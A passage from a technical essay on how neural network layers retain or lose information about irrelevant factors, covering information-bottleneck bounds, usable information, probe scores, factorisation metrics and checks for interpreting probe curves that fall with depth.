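|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.29 bits | 0.13 bits | 0.16 bits |
| (1, 1) | 0.79 bits | 0.29 bits | 0.50 bits |
| (4, 1) | 2.08 bits | 0.04 bits | 0.50 bits |
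| (4, 0.5) | 2.05 bits | 0.01 bits | 0.16 bits |

Moving the weights from (1, 1) to (4, 0.5) raises the input information from 0.79 to 2.05 bits and cuts the information about F from 0.29 to 0.01. Conversely, moving them from (4, 1) to (0, 1) lowers the input information from 2.08 to 0.50 bits and raises the information about F from 0.04 to 0.50.

Most of the loss of information about F comes from the increase in a, not from halving b. If b stays at 1 while a grows from 1 to 4, the information still drops from 0.29 to 0.04 bits. The neuron responds to F as strongly as before, but R masks that response, so an observer of T can no longer tell whether a high value came from F or from R. Someone who knows R can subtract 4R from T and is left with F + Z, so I(F;T|R) stays at 0.50 bits.

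The first three rows of the table show the same pattern as the linear student. Information about the input rises throughout, while information about the irrelevant factor rises and then falls, although neither weight ever shrinks. Saxe and colleagues do not say whether their curve for the irrelevant inputs treats the relevant ones as known, so the fall they report could come from shrinking weights, masking, or both.

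The effect of masking also depends on the other neurons in the layer, because the layer can keep a factor that seems to vanish from individual neurons. Suppose a second neuron computes 4R + Z′, with its own independent noise of variance 1. This neuron alone has no information about F, but an observer can use it to estimate R and subtract most of R from the first neuron. The pair therefore holds 0.30 bits about F, compared with 0.04 for the first neuron alone. As the second neuron's weight on R grows, the pair's information about F approaches the full 0.50 bits.

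*An image-computable model of speeded decision-making* (2024) found a gap like this in 75 convolutional networks that each modeled one person playing a computer game. The player has to report which way a target bird points and ignore the surrounding birds (the flankers). In the later layers, the average neuron's information about the flankers' direction fell markedly, but a classifier using the whole layer could still read that direction fairly well. The paper interprets this as a shift from neurons that each prefer one direction to a code spread over many neurons.

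### When low input information forces a factor out

Although the two quantities can move separately, one limits the other. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, define a nuisance as a variable that affects the input but is independent of the label. They prove that if F is a nuisance and T keeps all the label information in the input, then

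I(F;T) ≤ I(X;T) − I(X;Y).

The proof takes four steps:

1. The label and the factor can reach the layer only by way of the input. The data processing inequality therefore gives I(Y,F;T) ≤ I(X;T).
2. The joint information splits into two parts, I(Y,F;T) = I(F;T) + I(Y;T|F). Hence I(F;T) ≤ I(X;T) − I(Y;T|F).
3. Because Y and F are independent, I(Y;T|F) = H(Y) − H(Y|T,F). Knowing F as well as T cannot increase the uncertainty about Y, so this is at least H(Y) − H(Y|T), which is I(T;Y).
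4. Hence I(F;T) ≤ I(X;T) − I(T;Y). If T keeps all the label information, I(T;Y) equals I(X;Y), which gives the result.

Step 4 holds even for a layer that has lost some label information. Its right-hand side is the excess information from the generalisation bound of Kawaguchi and colleagues, so this quantity helps to bound the generalisation gap and also bounds how much information a layer can hold about any single nuisance.

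Suppose a layer carries 3 bits of information about its input, including all of a 1-bit label. It can then hold at most 2 bits about a factor independent of the label. If the total falls to 1.2 bits and the layer keeps all the label information, it can hold at most 0.2 bits about that factor. Enough total compression therefore guarantees the loss of information about irrelevant factors.

Compression isn't necessary for losing any particular factor. In the three-bit network, where the label is a, compare a layer that holds (a, b) with one that holds (a, c). Both have 2 bits of information about the input and 1 bit about the label, so the bound allows each of them 1 bit about b, but only the first has it. A layer could switch from (a, b) to (a, c) during training and lose b completely without moving on the information plane.

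Achille and Soatto also state a converse, that a layer with all the label information is invariant to all nuisances together only if it is minimal. They show that one can always write the input as a function of the label and some variable N that is independent of the label. For that N, the bound becomes an equality, apart from a correction of at most H(Y|X), which is zero when the input determines the label. In the three-bit network, N is the pair (b, c), and to lose all of it, a layer must reduce its information about the input to 1 bit. In a real data set, N would combine everything irrelevant about an image and need not match a recognisable property such as position.

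One of their experiments shows what such a loss might look like. They trained networks to recognise 40 attributes of faces while penalising the information in the weights, which in their theory also limits information about the input. They then trained a generator to rebuild each face from the network's activity. With a stronger penalty, the generator still reproduced hair colour and expression but produced new backgrounds and hairstyles. The images suggest that the networks lost those details, but a generator may fail to use details that the activity still contains.

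The requirement that F be independent of the label excludes many factors of interest. If every cow in a data set stands on grass and every camel on sand, a layer that identifies the animal also identifies the ground. A minimal layer would then have no excess information and still hold 1 bit about the ground, so the bound fails. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Information Bottleneck*, avoid the problem by comparing only inputs from the same class or group of classes. With classes as the groups, their inequality is

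I(F;T|Y) ≤ I(X;T|Y).

It requires only that, within each class, the factor reaches the layer through the input. For the animals, the class and the kind of ground are then both fixed, leaving variation such as the shade of the grass.

Zhang and colleagues use the inequality to argue for a training penalty on within-class information in addition to the usual penalty on input information. They construct representations that have equal input information but divide it differently between the class and everything else. For example, a layer that holds only a and a layer that holds only b each have 1 bit of input information, but only the second layer's bit is within-class information. The extra penalty still doesn't target a chosen factor, since (a, b) and (a, c) each have 1 bit of within-class information. Zhang and colleagues accept that their quantity sets an upper limit on the information about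 a nuisance but does not measure it.

### Two hard cases

The bound is useful only when information about the input is finite and can change. This excludes ordinary noiseless networks, where that information is generally infinite or fixed at log₂ n.

If a continuous input has two independent coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and a layer copies x₁ but drops x₂, the layer has zero information about x₂. Its information about the input is still infinite, as it was before x₂ was dropped, because the layer records x₁ exactly. The bound therefore implies only that the information about x₂ is at most infinity.

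Information about a single factor is the better measure here, but it can jump from infinity to zero. If the layer holds x₁ and 0.000001·x₂, its information about x₂ is infinite too, because one could multiply the second number by a million and recover x₂ exactly. It falls to zero only when the weight on x₂ is exactly zero. Adding noise for the analysis removes the jump, but the values then depend on the size of the noise, as the disputed estimates of input information did. Likewise, if the linear student's hidden layer had at least 100 neurons and weights of full rank, one could have recovered all 70 irrelevant inputs from its noiseless activity at every stage of training.

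Noiseless layers don't always give such extreme values. If a single neuron computes 4R + F without noise, its information about the input is infinite, but its information about F is only ½ log₂(17/16), or about 0.04 bits, because R masks F. Given R, the neuron determines F exactly, and its information about F becomes infinite.

A finite data set causes the opposite trouble. When every data point has its own activity pattern, as Geiger expects in most networks, the layer retains every factor as fully as it retains the label. The activity identifies the data point, and the data point has a known position, colour and file name, so

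I(F;T) = H(F)

for every F one cares to define. Even if somebody tossed a coin for each image and wrote down the result, the layer would hold 1 bit about the tosses.

The layer that copies x₁ and drops x₂ shows how misleading this can be. If we draw 1,000 points and let F be the sign of x₂, the layer's true information about F is zero. But all 1,000 values of x₁ in the sample are different, so each one identifies a single point and therefore the sign of its x₂. The calculation gives about 1 bit, the maximum possible. A decoder that memorised the 1,000 pairs would get every one right but do no better than chance on new points.

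The three-bit network doesn't have this problem because its data include every combination of a, b and c. When a layer drops b, inputs that differ only in b produce the same output from that layer, and the measured information falls. Photographs in a dataset rarely differ in only one factor, so the exact measure can be as high when a layer drops a factor as when it keeps them all.

### Following an irrelevant factor through training

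Testing a decoder on new data avoids the false bit. Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2020), in *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training*, define usable information as

I_u(T;F) = H(F) − L,

where L is the average loss, in bits, of a small neural network that tries to predict F from T on examples it has not seen. A decoder that has learned nothing useful has a loss of about H(F) and so scores about zero. The true factor information is at least as large as this score, since a better decoder might extract more.

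They first used a task from neuroscience. A network receives the proportions of red and green squares on a checkerboard and the colours of a left and a right target, and has to choose the target that matches the checkerboard's dominant colour. The network needs the dominant colour to find the correct direction, left or right. But the target colours are random, so the dominant colour is independent of the correct direction and is a nuisance in Achille and Soatto's sense. In a small ReLU network, usable information about the dominant colour decreased with depth and was about zero in the last layer, which kept the full bit of information about direction.

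This outcome depended on the starting weights. When Kleinman and colleagues trained the network to report the colour for 20 epochs before switching to the direction, the last layer still held a good deal of colour information at the end, so training does not always remove a factor that is irrelevant to the task.

They then trained ResNet-18 to classify CIFAR-10 images by whether they belonged to an even- or odd-numbered class. The original class carries 3.32 bits, of which this task needs only 1. Usable information about the original class rose early in training, then fell at around epoch 100, until the last layer held no more than the even-or-odd answer. The within-class version of the bound applies here, but the version for independent factors does not, because the original class determines the label.

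Kleinman and colleagues see this as support for the 2017 account. It is better support than the binned estimates gave, because neither bins nor added noise can have produced it, but it concerns one chosen factor and not the whole input. The rise and fall was also not visible on CIFAR-100, with 100 classes in 20 groups, although the network ended with little unnecessary class information. On CIFAR-10, the fall appeared only with batches of 128 images or fewer and with high learning rates. Gradient noise could be the cause. But the networks that kept the extra information may simply have changed less, because larger batches mean fewer updates per epoch and lower learning rates mean smaller updates.

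Most irrelevant factors do not disappear completely. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained AlexNet, a convolutional network, to classify artificial images by shape, texture or colour, which varied independently. Linear decoders generally recovered the two irrelevant factors less accurately from the trained network than from an untrained one, but still better than chance. Their accuracy also fell from the last convolutional layer through the fully connected layers, but it fell in the same way in the untrained network, whose random weights could not have learned which factor to discard.

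## Reading a fall in probe and factorisation scores with depth

Researchers often find, as Hermann and Lampinen did, that probes predict an object's colour or position less accurately from later layers than from earlier ones. Such a fall does not by itself show the loss of irrelevant information that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby described, because a probe score only sets a lower limit on the factor information I(F;T), and this limit can drop while the information stays the same.

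### Probe scores as lower bounds

A probe takes a layer's activity t and assigns a probability q(f|t) to each value f of the factor. Its cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ q(f|t) over new examples, so it is low when the probe gives high probabilities to the correct values. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, divide this loss into two parts:

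cross-entropy = H(F|T) + average of D[p(f|t) ‖ q(f|t)].

H(F|T) is the uncertainty that would remain with the best possible decoder. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D between the true probabilities and the probe's is never negative. Therefore

I(F;T) = H(F) − H(F|T) ≥ H(F) − cross-entropy.

Suppose F is the horizontal position of an object, with ten equally likely values, so H(F) is 3.3 bits. A linear probe has a cross-entropy of 0.9 bits at layer 4 and 2.1 bits at layer 8, so its scores are 2.4 and 1.2 bits. Both layers could still hold all 3.3 bits. The cross-entropy would then be entirely the probe's own error, and only this error would have grown with depth.

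A rising curve is more informative than a falling one. If the scores were 1.2 bits at layer 4 and 2.4 bits at layer 8, then by the data processing inequality layer 4 would also hold at least 2.4 bits, so its probe would have missed at least half of the information there. These conclusions assume that the test set is large enough to keep chance errors in the scores small, and that each probe reads the whole layer.

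Many studies report accuracy instead of cross-entropy, and the two can give different impressions. In the three-bit network, let the factor be b, and suppose that a layer holds (a, a ⊕ b). As in the earlier XOR example, the layer holds the full 1 bit about the factor, but a linear classifier gets at most 75% of cases right. Logistic regression, the usual linear probe, does even worse. Because b is independent of each individual neuron, the probe minimises cross-entropy by always assigning b a probability of one half, so it scores 0 bits. If the previous layer held (a, b), the linear score would fall from 1 bit to 0 even though the step between the layers is exactly reversible.

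### Usable information can rise with depth

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, built the limits of the decoder into the definition of information. One first chooses a predictive family V, the set of decoders that an observer may use. Each decoder turns a layer's activity into probabilities for F, and the family must also include decoders that ignore the activity. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average loss within the family:

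H_V(F|T) = min over q in V of the average of −log₂ q(F|T).

Usable information, which Kleinman and colleagues estimated with small neural networks, is the improvement on the lowest loss that the family can reach without the activity:

I_V(T→F) = H_V(F) − H_V(F|T).

If V contains every possible function, the usable information I_V equals the mutual information. If V is logistic regression, I_V is the score of a perfectly trained linear probe. For a continuous factor F, researchers usually report R², the share of the factor's variance that a regression explains. Xu and colleagues show that when the decoders are linear and predict a Gaussian of fixed width, I_V is proportional to R² times the variance of F.

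Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase with processing. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. Anyone with unlimited computing power could recover the plaintext from the ciphertext, so decryption adds no mutual information. But for a reader who cannot break the code, decryption raises the usable information from almost zero.

One more layer has the same effect in the XOR example. Let s = a + (a ⊕ b), and let the next layer hold s and ReLU(s − 1). Then b = s − 2·ReLU(s − 1), so a linear probe on that layer can compute b.

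| Layer's activity | Input information | Information about b | Usable by logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a, a ⊕ b) | 2 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| (s, ReLU(s − 1)) | 1.5 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The later layer has lost half a bit of information about the input, because s = 1 both when a = 0, b = 1 and when a = 1, b = 1. Yet a linear probe can decode b perfectly from this layer, though it could not decode b at all from the earlier one.

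Xu and colleagues also prove that one can estimate usable information from N examples with an error that typically shrinks like 1/√N, as long as the family of decoders is not too complex. The guarantee can still be loose. For linear decoders with inputs and targets of length at most 1, they bound the error at about 0.3 nats with 90% confidence when N is 10,000, but the usable information itself cannot exceed 0.5 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits).

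Curves for only some of the images, such as those with small objects, also require caution. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version of the measure for single examples, which is negative when the decoder would have done better by ignoring the input. One can average these values over any subgroup, but the average is not the subgroup's usable information, because the decoder learned from a different mix of examples.

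### Whether a probe should be simple or powerful

Pimentel and colleagues recommend using the best-performing probe available when the aim is to estimate mutual information. A probe with a lower held-out cross-entropy gives an estimate closer to the true value, however complex the probe is. They therefore reject, for this purpose, many researchers' preference for simple probes, which comes from the concern that a powerful probe might learn the task itself instead of revealing what the layer represents.

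Pimentel and colleagues also argue that the true value may not be worth estimating. BERT, a language model, turns a sentence into one vector per token. They assume that it never produces exactly the same vector for tokens in different sentences or positions. This assumption is mild, for the same reason that noiseless layers rarely merge two inputs, but it ignores the limited precision of computers. If it holds, the vectors determine the sentence, so they carry as much information about a word's part of speech as the sentence does. If it also holds in every layer of a language model, factor information is constant with depth. Any fall in a probe curve would then occur because the factor becomes harder for the probe to extract.

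Their experiments show how large that difficulty can be. They compared BERT's vectors with a control that gives each word the same vector in every context. Under their assumption, the control can be computed from BERT's vector, so it cannot hold more information. Yet when they probed for part of speech, BERT's estimate was higher than the control's in only five of eleven languages. Any shortfall in the other six must come from the probes. For dependency labels, which name the grammatical relation between two words, BERT's estimates were higher in every language tested, but by at most 12%.

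Pimentel and colleagues conclude that the field needs a formal definition of how easy information is to extract. Usable information is one such definition. The right probe then depends on the question. A powerful probe gives better evidence that a factor is present, while a linear probe measures what a single linear readout, such as a classifier's final layer, could get from the activity.

### Factorisation, invariance and decodability

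A network can keep a factor and still stop it from interfering with the label, by representing the two along separate directions of activity. Lindsey and Issa (2024), in *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks*, measure this separation with a factorisation score. For a factor F such as an object's pose, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Start with 100 scenes and make ten versions of each that differ only in F.
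2. Compute the variance of the activity across the ten versions, add it up over all neurons, and average over the scenes. Call the result V_F.
3. Average the activity over the ten versions of each scene, which removes most of the effect of F. Find the principal components that hold 90% of the variance of these averages. They span the directions that the other factors use.
4. Repeat step 2 for only the part of the activity that lies in those directions. Call the result V_F,other.

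The two scores are

factorisation = 1 − V_F,other / V_F,

invariance = 1 − V_F / V_all,

where V_all is the variance caused by all the factors together. Factorisation is 1 when F and the other factors use perpendicular directions, and 0 when all the variance due to F lies in the directions of the others. Invariance is close to 1 when changing F barely alters the activity.

Neither score measures information. Let R and F be independent factors that are each −1 or 1 with equal probability, and consider five noiseless layers of two neurons:

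| Activity | Factorisation of F | Invariance to F | Best linear classifier for F | Information about F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (R, F) | 1 | 0.50 | 100% | 1 bit |
| (R, 0.1F) | 1 | 0.99 | 100% | 1 bit |
| (R + F, F) | 0.50 | 0.33 | 100% | 1 bit |
| (R + 0.5F, 0) | 0 | 0.80 | 75% | 1 bit |
| (R, 0) | undefined | 1 | 50% | 0 bits |

In the second layer, F has shrunk so much that invariance is almost complete, but F can still be read perfectly. In the fourth, both factors lie along one line. The four possible values, from −1.5 to 1.5, still identify F, but F alternates along the line, so a single threshold classifies only three of the four correctly. Only the last layer has lost F, and there the factorisation score is zero divided by zero. When a factor has nearly vanished, the score is a ratio of two tiny numbers and can vary widely.

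Layer width also affects factorisation. If the variance due to F were spread evenly over d dimensions, and the other factors used k of them, factorisation would be 1 − k/d. With k = 20, that is 0.98 in a layer of 1,000 neurons and 0.80 in a layer of 100, so narrowing alone could cause a fall of this size. Lindsey and Issa note the effect of dimension and compare their scores for brain recordings with those from shuffled labels. They also compute a score that does not need the 90% threshold, using the overlap of two covariance matrices, and their main findings held with both scores.

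Features are harder to decode from noisy, scarce data when their directions overlap. In a simulation with ten binary features, Lindsey and Issa tilted the directions of two features towards each other. Linear classifiers trained on a few noisy examples became less accurate, even though the features remained linearly separable.

They then tested the same idea on recordings from macaques, with 128 sites in V4, a middle stage of the visual pathway, and 128 in inferior temporal cortex (IT), a later stage. They shifted the average response to each object so that differences between objects lay along the directions in which responses to a single object varied most. This rotation left invariance unchanged, because it preserved the amount of variance within and between objects, but it made a classifier much less accurate at identifying the 64 objects. Since only the angle between the two sources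 of variance changed, this is good evidence that overlap itself harms decoding.

The network results are less useful for interpreting a curve over depth, because Lindsey and Issa did not follow the scores from a network's first layer to its last. They scored many trained networks near their final layers and compared them with an untrained ResNet-50. Training raised factorisation for all four factors they studied, which were background, lighting, object pose and camera viewpoint. It typically raised invariance to background and lighting but lowered it for pose and viewpoint. Training on images therefore does not generally make a network invariant to everything except the object's class.

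### Factors that become easier to read with depth

Hermann and Lampinen cite an experiment by Hong and colleagues (2016) in which decoding accuracy rose with depth. Hong and colleagues recorded from V4 and the later visual area IT while macaques viewed 5,760 images of 64 objects from eight categories. The objects varied in position, size and pose, and appeared against unrelated photographic backgrounds. Linear decoders recovered all the measured properties more accurately from IT than from V4, including position, which researchers had often considered a low-level feature.

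A network that Hong and colleagues trained only to categorise photographs behaved similarly. Its top hidden layer gave the best performance on every task, including estimating properties unrelated to category. The earlier layers must have contained at least as much information about position, so performance improved because the top layer held that information in a more convenient form. This reasoning is weaker for the brain, because the electrodes sampled only a small part of V4 and the pathway is not a strict chain.

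This is an old network by current standards, and later comparisons have given mixed results. *Orthogonal Representations of Object Shape and Category in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and Human Visual Cortex* found that, in human brain scans, information about shape fell from 18% in the first visual area to 10% in the anterior part of the ventral pathway, while information about category rose from −6% to 40%. These percentages come from representational similarity, which tests whether pictures that are alike in shape or category also produce similar activity. The similarity in activity can weaken even if a decoder could still identify the shape. In the tree shrew, a small mammal, *A compressed hierarchy for visual form processing in the tree shrew* reports the best decoding of object features in V2, an early visual area in primates.

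### Five causes of a falling probe score

A probe's score for a factor can fall with depth for five reasons: the network loses the factor, the factor's signal weakens, its code becomes nonlinear, other factors mask it, or the layer width or the adequacy of the probe's training sample changes.

Information about F is truly lost when different values of F no longer produce distinguishable activity. Some architectures cause this by design. For example, many image classifiers average each feature over all image positions before the final layer, so two feature maps with the same values in different positions produce the same output. To test whether a layer still holds F, one can train a decoder to reconstruct the input from that layer, then check whether F is correct in reconstructions of new images where F varies independently of everything else. If F is correct, the layer still holds it, but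 an incorrect F doesn't prove loss because the decoder may have failed.

Overall reconstruction error is not enough for this check, because a small object's colour may account for only 1% of the variance in an image's pixels. A reconstruction could then explain 99% of the variance and still get every such colour wrong.

A weaker signal doesn't lower the score of an ideal probe on a noiseless layer, but many real probes include a penalty on large weights, which discourages them from amplifying a small signal. Short training can have the same effect. Hermann and Lampinen guarded against this by trying 36 combinations of learning rate and weight penalty for each decoder and keeping the best. Another safeguard is to rescale all directions of the activity to equal variance before training the probe.

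One can test whether a weak signal would matter in practice by adding noise with a standard deviation that is a fixed fraction of the layer's typical activity. Shrinking the whole layer then has no effect, unlike in the rescaling example with fixed noise, but shrinking the signal for F relative to the rest of the layer makes F harder to decode. If a neuron encodes F as ±1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, a decoder is almost always right. If the signal shrinks to ±0.1 while the rest of the layer stays the same, the decoder is right 84% of the time.

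Detecting a nonlinear code, such as the one in the XOR layer, requires a stronger decoder. That decoder also needs a control, which is to train it on shuffled values of F. If it then predicts the shuffled values on new examples better than chance, the test is faulty, perhaps because the training and test sets contain near-duplicates.

Hermann and Lampinen applied stronger decoders to a five-layer network whose input was 32 binary digits. Half of the digits contained an easy feature, which a linear layer could extract, and the other half contained a difficult one, the XOR of two digits. The difficult feature agreed with the label 90% of the time, and the researchers varied how often the easy one did. When the easy feature agreed 80% of the time, the network already relied on it more, even though it was less reliable. Linear probes on that network's last hidden layer recovered the difficult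 feature poorly, and a decoder with 64 hidden neurons, trained on 2,048 examples, did only slightly better.

Nonlinear coding of the XOR therefore seems an unlikely explanation, though a larger decoder might have found more. Partial loss of information about the individual digits fits better. Probes could still decode single digits with about 80% accuracy, even when the feature they belonged to did not predict the label. A moderate loss of information about each digit can look like a severe loss of information about their XOR. If a decoder gets each of two digits right 80% of the time, with independent errors, it gets their XOR right only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time.

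Masking by other factors requires a different check, because no decoder can undo it from the activity alone. One can train the probe on inputs that have the same values of the other factors, or give it those values. The score then estimates I(F;T|R), which stayed high in the two-factor neuron while I(F;T) fell.

A recovery in this test does not always mean masking. In the XOR layer, the second neuron equals b when a is 0 and 1 − b when a is 1, so separate linear probes for the two values of a always predict b correctly, even though b is not masked. A strong decoder can distinguish the two cases because it can recover b from the XOR layer alone, but can recover a masked factor only if it also receives the factor that masks it.

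Finally, the score can change because the layers differ in width, or because the probe has too few examples for a wide layer. Suppose that a linear function of the activity explains 80% of the variance of an object's position in two layers, one with 100 neurons and one with 800. For ordinary least squares with Gaussian activity, the expected error on new examples exceeds the unavoidable error by a factor of

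1 + d/(N − d − 1),

where d is the number of neurons and N the number of training examples. With 1,000 examples, R² is about 0.78 in the narrow layer and zero in the wide one. With 10,000 examples, it is 0.80 and 0.78. A curve of score against sample size would reveal the problem. Projecting every layer onto the same number of random directions makes the widths equal, although it may also discard part of the factor.

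Hermann and Lampinen tested linear decoders on two untrained networks, using images of a large letter made up of small copies of another letter. The decoders identified both letters with more than 60% accuracy from AlexNet's last convolutional layer, but with only about 25% accuracy from ResNet-50's, where chance was 4.3%. ResNet-50's score may be low because the decoder had too little data. Its layer has about 100,000 outputs, compared with about 9,000 for AlexNet's, and the data set had only 3,250 images.

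### Untrained networks as a baseline

The simplest way to avoid mistaking an effect of architecture for an effect of learning is to compare the trained network with an untrained one of the same shape. Scores in Hermann and Lampinen's AlexNet fell through the fully connected layers even before training, perhaps because those layers had only 29 neurons each. The trained network scored lower than the untrained one at the same layer, which is better evidence than the fall across layers that training caused the network to discard the factor.

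Training can suppress even a factor that predicts the label. Hermann and Lampinen trained AlexNet on data in which shape and colour predicted the label equally well. Colour was almost perfectly readable from the trained network, but shape was harder to read than in an untrained one, at both the last convolutional layer and the first fully connected layer. The bottleneck theory would allow this, since shape adds no information about the label once the network has colour. But a reader who saw only the fall in the shape score could wrongly conclude that shape did not predict the label.

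Probe scores can also both rise and fall within one network during training. In the 32-digit task, the easy feature matched the label 65% of the time, and probes decoded it with about 75% accuracy before training. Its score jumped early in training, then declined as the network learned the difficult feature, but stayed above chance. This timing resembles fitting followed by compression, but the easy feature was only weakly related to the label, and the difficult feature's score rose as the easy feature's score fell.

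### How much of its input each layer preserves

A factor can become harder to read at a given layer because that layer discards it or because an earlier layer has already changed it. Spiridonov and colleagues distinguished these possibilities by reconstructing each layer's immediate input, one small patch at a time. The input was usually harder to recover at deeper layers, but depth was often not the best predictor of how well it could be recovered.

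A better predictor was effective compression. This is the number of principal components needed to hold 98% of the variance of the input patches, divided by the number of output channels. Its rank correlation with recoverability ranged from −0.55 to −0.91 across the networks. In ResNet-50, depth had a correlation of only −0.28, which was not significant. Four layers of that network each turn 1,152 inputs into 128 outputs:

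| Layer, in order of depth | Effective compression | Recoverability (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 6.8 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 7.6 | 0.38 |

All four layers have the same nominal width, so the jump at the second layer reflects the simpler structure of the patches it receives.

To find out what learning contributes, Spiridonov and colleagues replaced one layer's trained weights with random ones and kept its input the same. The average difference in R² ranged from −0.103 to +0.039 across 13 trained networks. It was negative in ten of them, meaning that the trained weights preserved less than the random ones. These differences are small compared to the usual fall over depth.

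Training still shapes the activity that later layers receive. In the last layer of a ResNet-18, R² was 0.93 after training on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 but 0.49 after training on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. Layers with random weights showed almost the same average difference between the two data sets, so the difference came from the layer's input rather than its own weights. A control that randomises only one layer's weights would miss such an effect, whereas a completely untrained network includes the effect of architecture at every layer.

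Spiridonov and colleagues also tested stronger decoders. In layers with a real bottleneck, the score kept rising as the decoders got wider, so the linear figures are lower bounds. In 18 of 20 comparisons, the widest decoder agreed with the linear one on whether trained or random weights preserved more. The shuffled control was less reassuring, because the widest decoders averaged an R² of 0.12 on shuffled targets, and more layers exceeded the limit of 0.1 than the researchers had allowed in advance.

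Their most useful test for interpreting probe curves used binary patches of 3 × 3 pixels, for which they could calculate the true information. They added noise of 0.1, 0.3 or 1 times the scale of the activity, because without noise almost every layer would have kept all the information. Across all the layers, the rank correlation with the true information was 0.85 for the linear score and 0.97 for the best possible decoder's score. But when they compared layers trained on a task with random ones, the linear score was higher for the layer that kept more information in only 68% of pairs, compared with 90% for the best possible decoder's score.

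Even with the best decoder, R² and mutual information still disagreed because R² gives most weight to the directions in which the input varies most, while mutual information includes every direction that stands out from the noise. In a Gaussian model of one ResNet-18 layer, the trained filters carried 206 bits about their input and random filters 261. In two deeper layers, trained filters again carried less information than random ones, yet at low noise they allowed a better reconstruction because training had favoured the directions with high variance.

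### One falling curve and six checks

The linear probe's score for horizontal position fell from 2.4 bits at layer 4 to 1.2 bits at layer 8. The table shows what one could conclude from each of six possible results on its own.

| Check | Possible result | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network of the same shape | Its score also falls by 1.2 bits | Architecture is enough to produce a fall of this size |
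| More training examples and equal layer widths | Layer 8 rises to 2.4 bits | The fall came from layer width or too few probe examples |
| Equal variance in every direction | Layer 8 rises to 2.4 bits | The signal for position was weak but still readable |
| Larger nonlinear decoder | Layer 8 rises to 2.4 bits | The layer holds position in a nonlinear form |
| Object identity and size supplied to the probe | Layer 8 rises to 2.4 bits, but a nonlinear decoder without them stays at 1.2 | Identity or size probably masks position |
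| Reconstruction of the image from layer 8 | New objects appear in the right places | The layer still holds position |

The object's identity and size must also be supplied when scoring layer 4. If this raised the score to 3.2 bits at layer 4 and 2.4 bits at layer 8, masking would explain why both original scores were low, but the fall of 0.8 bits between the layers would still need an explanation.

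A factorisation score can help in choosing which check to try first. If the score for position fell from 0.9 to 0.4 over the same layers, position would share more of its directions with other factors, and masking would be a plausible explanation. If the score stayed at 0.9 while invariance rose, a weaker signal would be a more likely explanation.

If none of the checks raises the score at layer 8, true loss is more plausible, but a decoder that nobody has tried might still succeed. A more direct test uses sets of ten images that differ only in the object's position. If layer 8 produces exactly the same activity for all ten images in every set, it holds no information about position for any decoder to find. If the activities differ slightly, one can add increasing amounts of noise and record when decoding fails. This would support a limited but testable claim, for example that a decoder can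 still read position when the noise is 1% of the layer's typical activity, but not when it is 10%.
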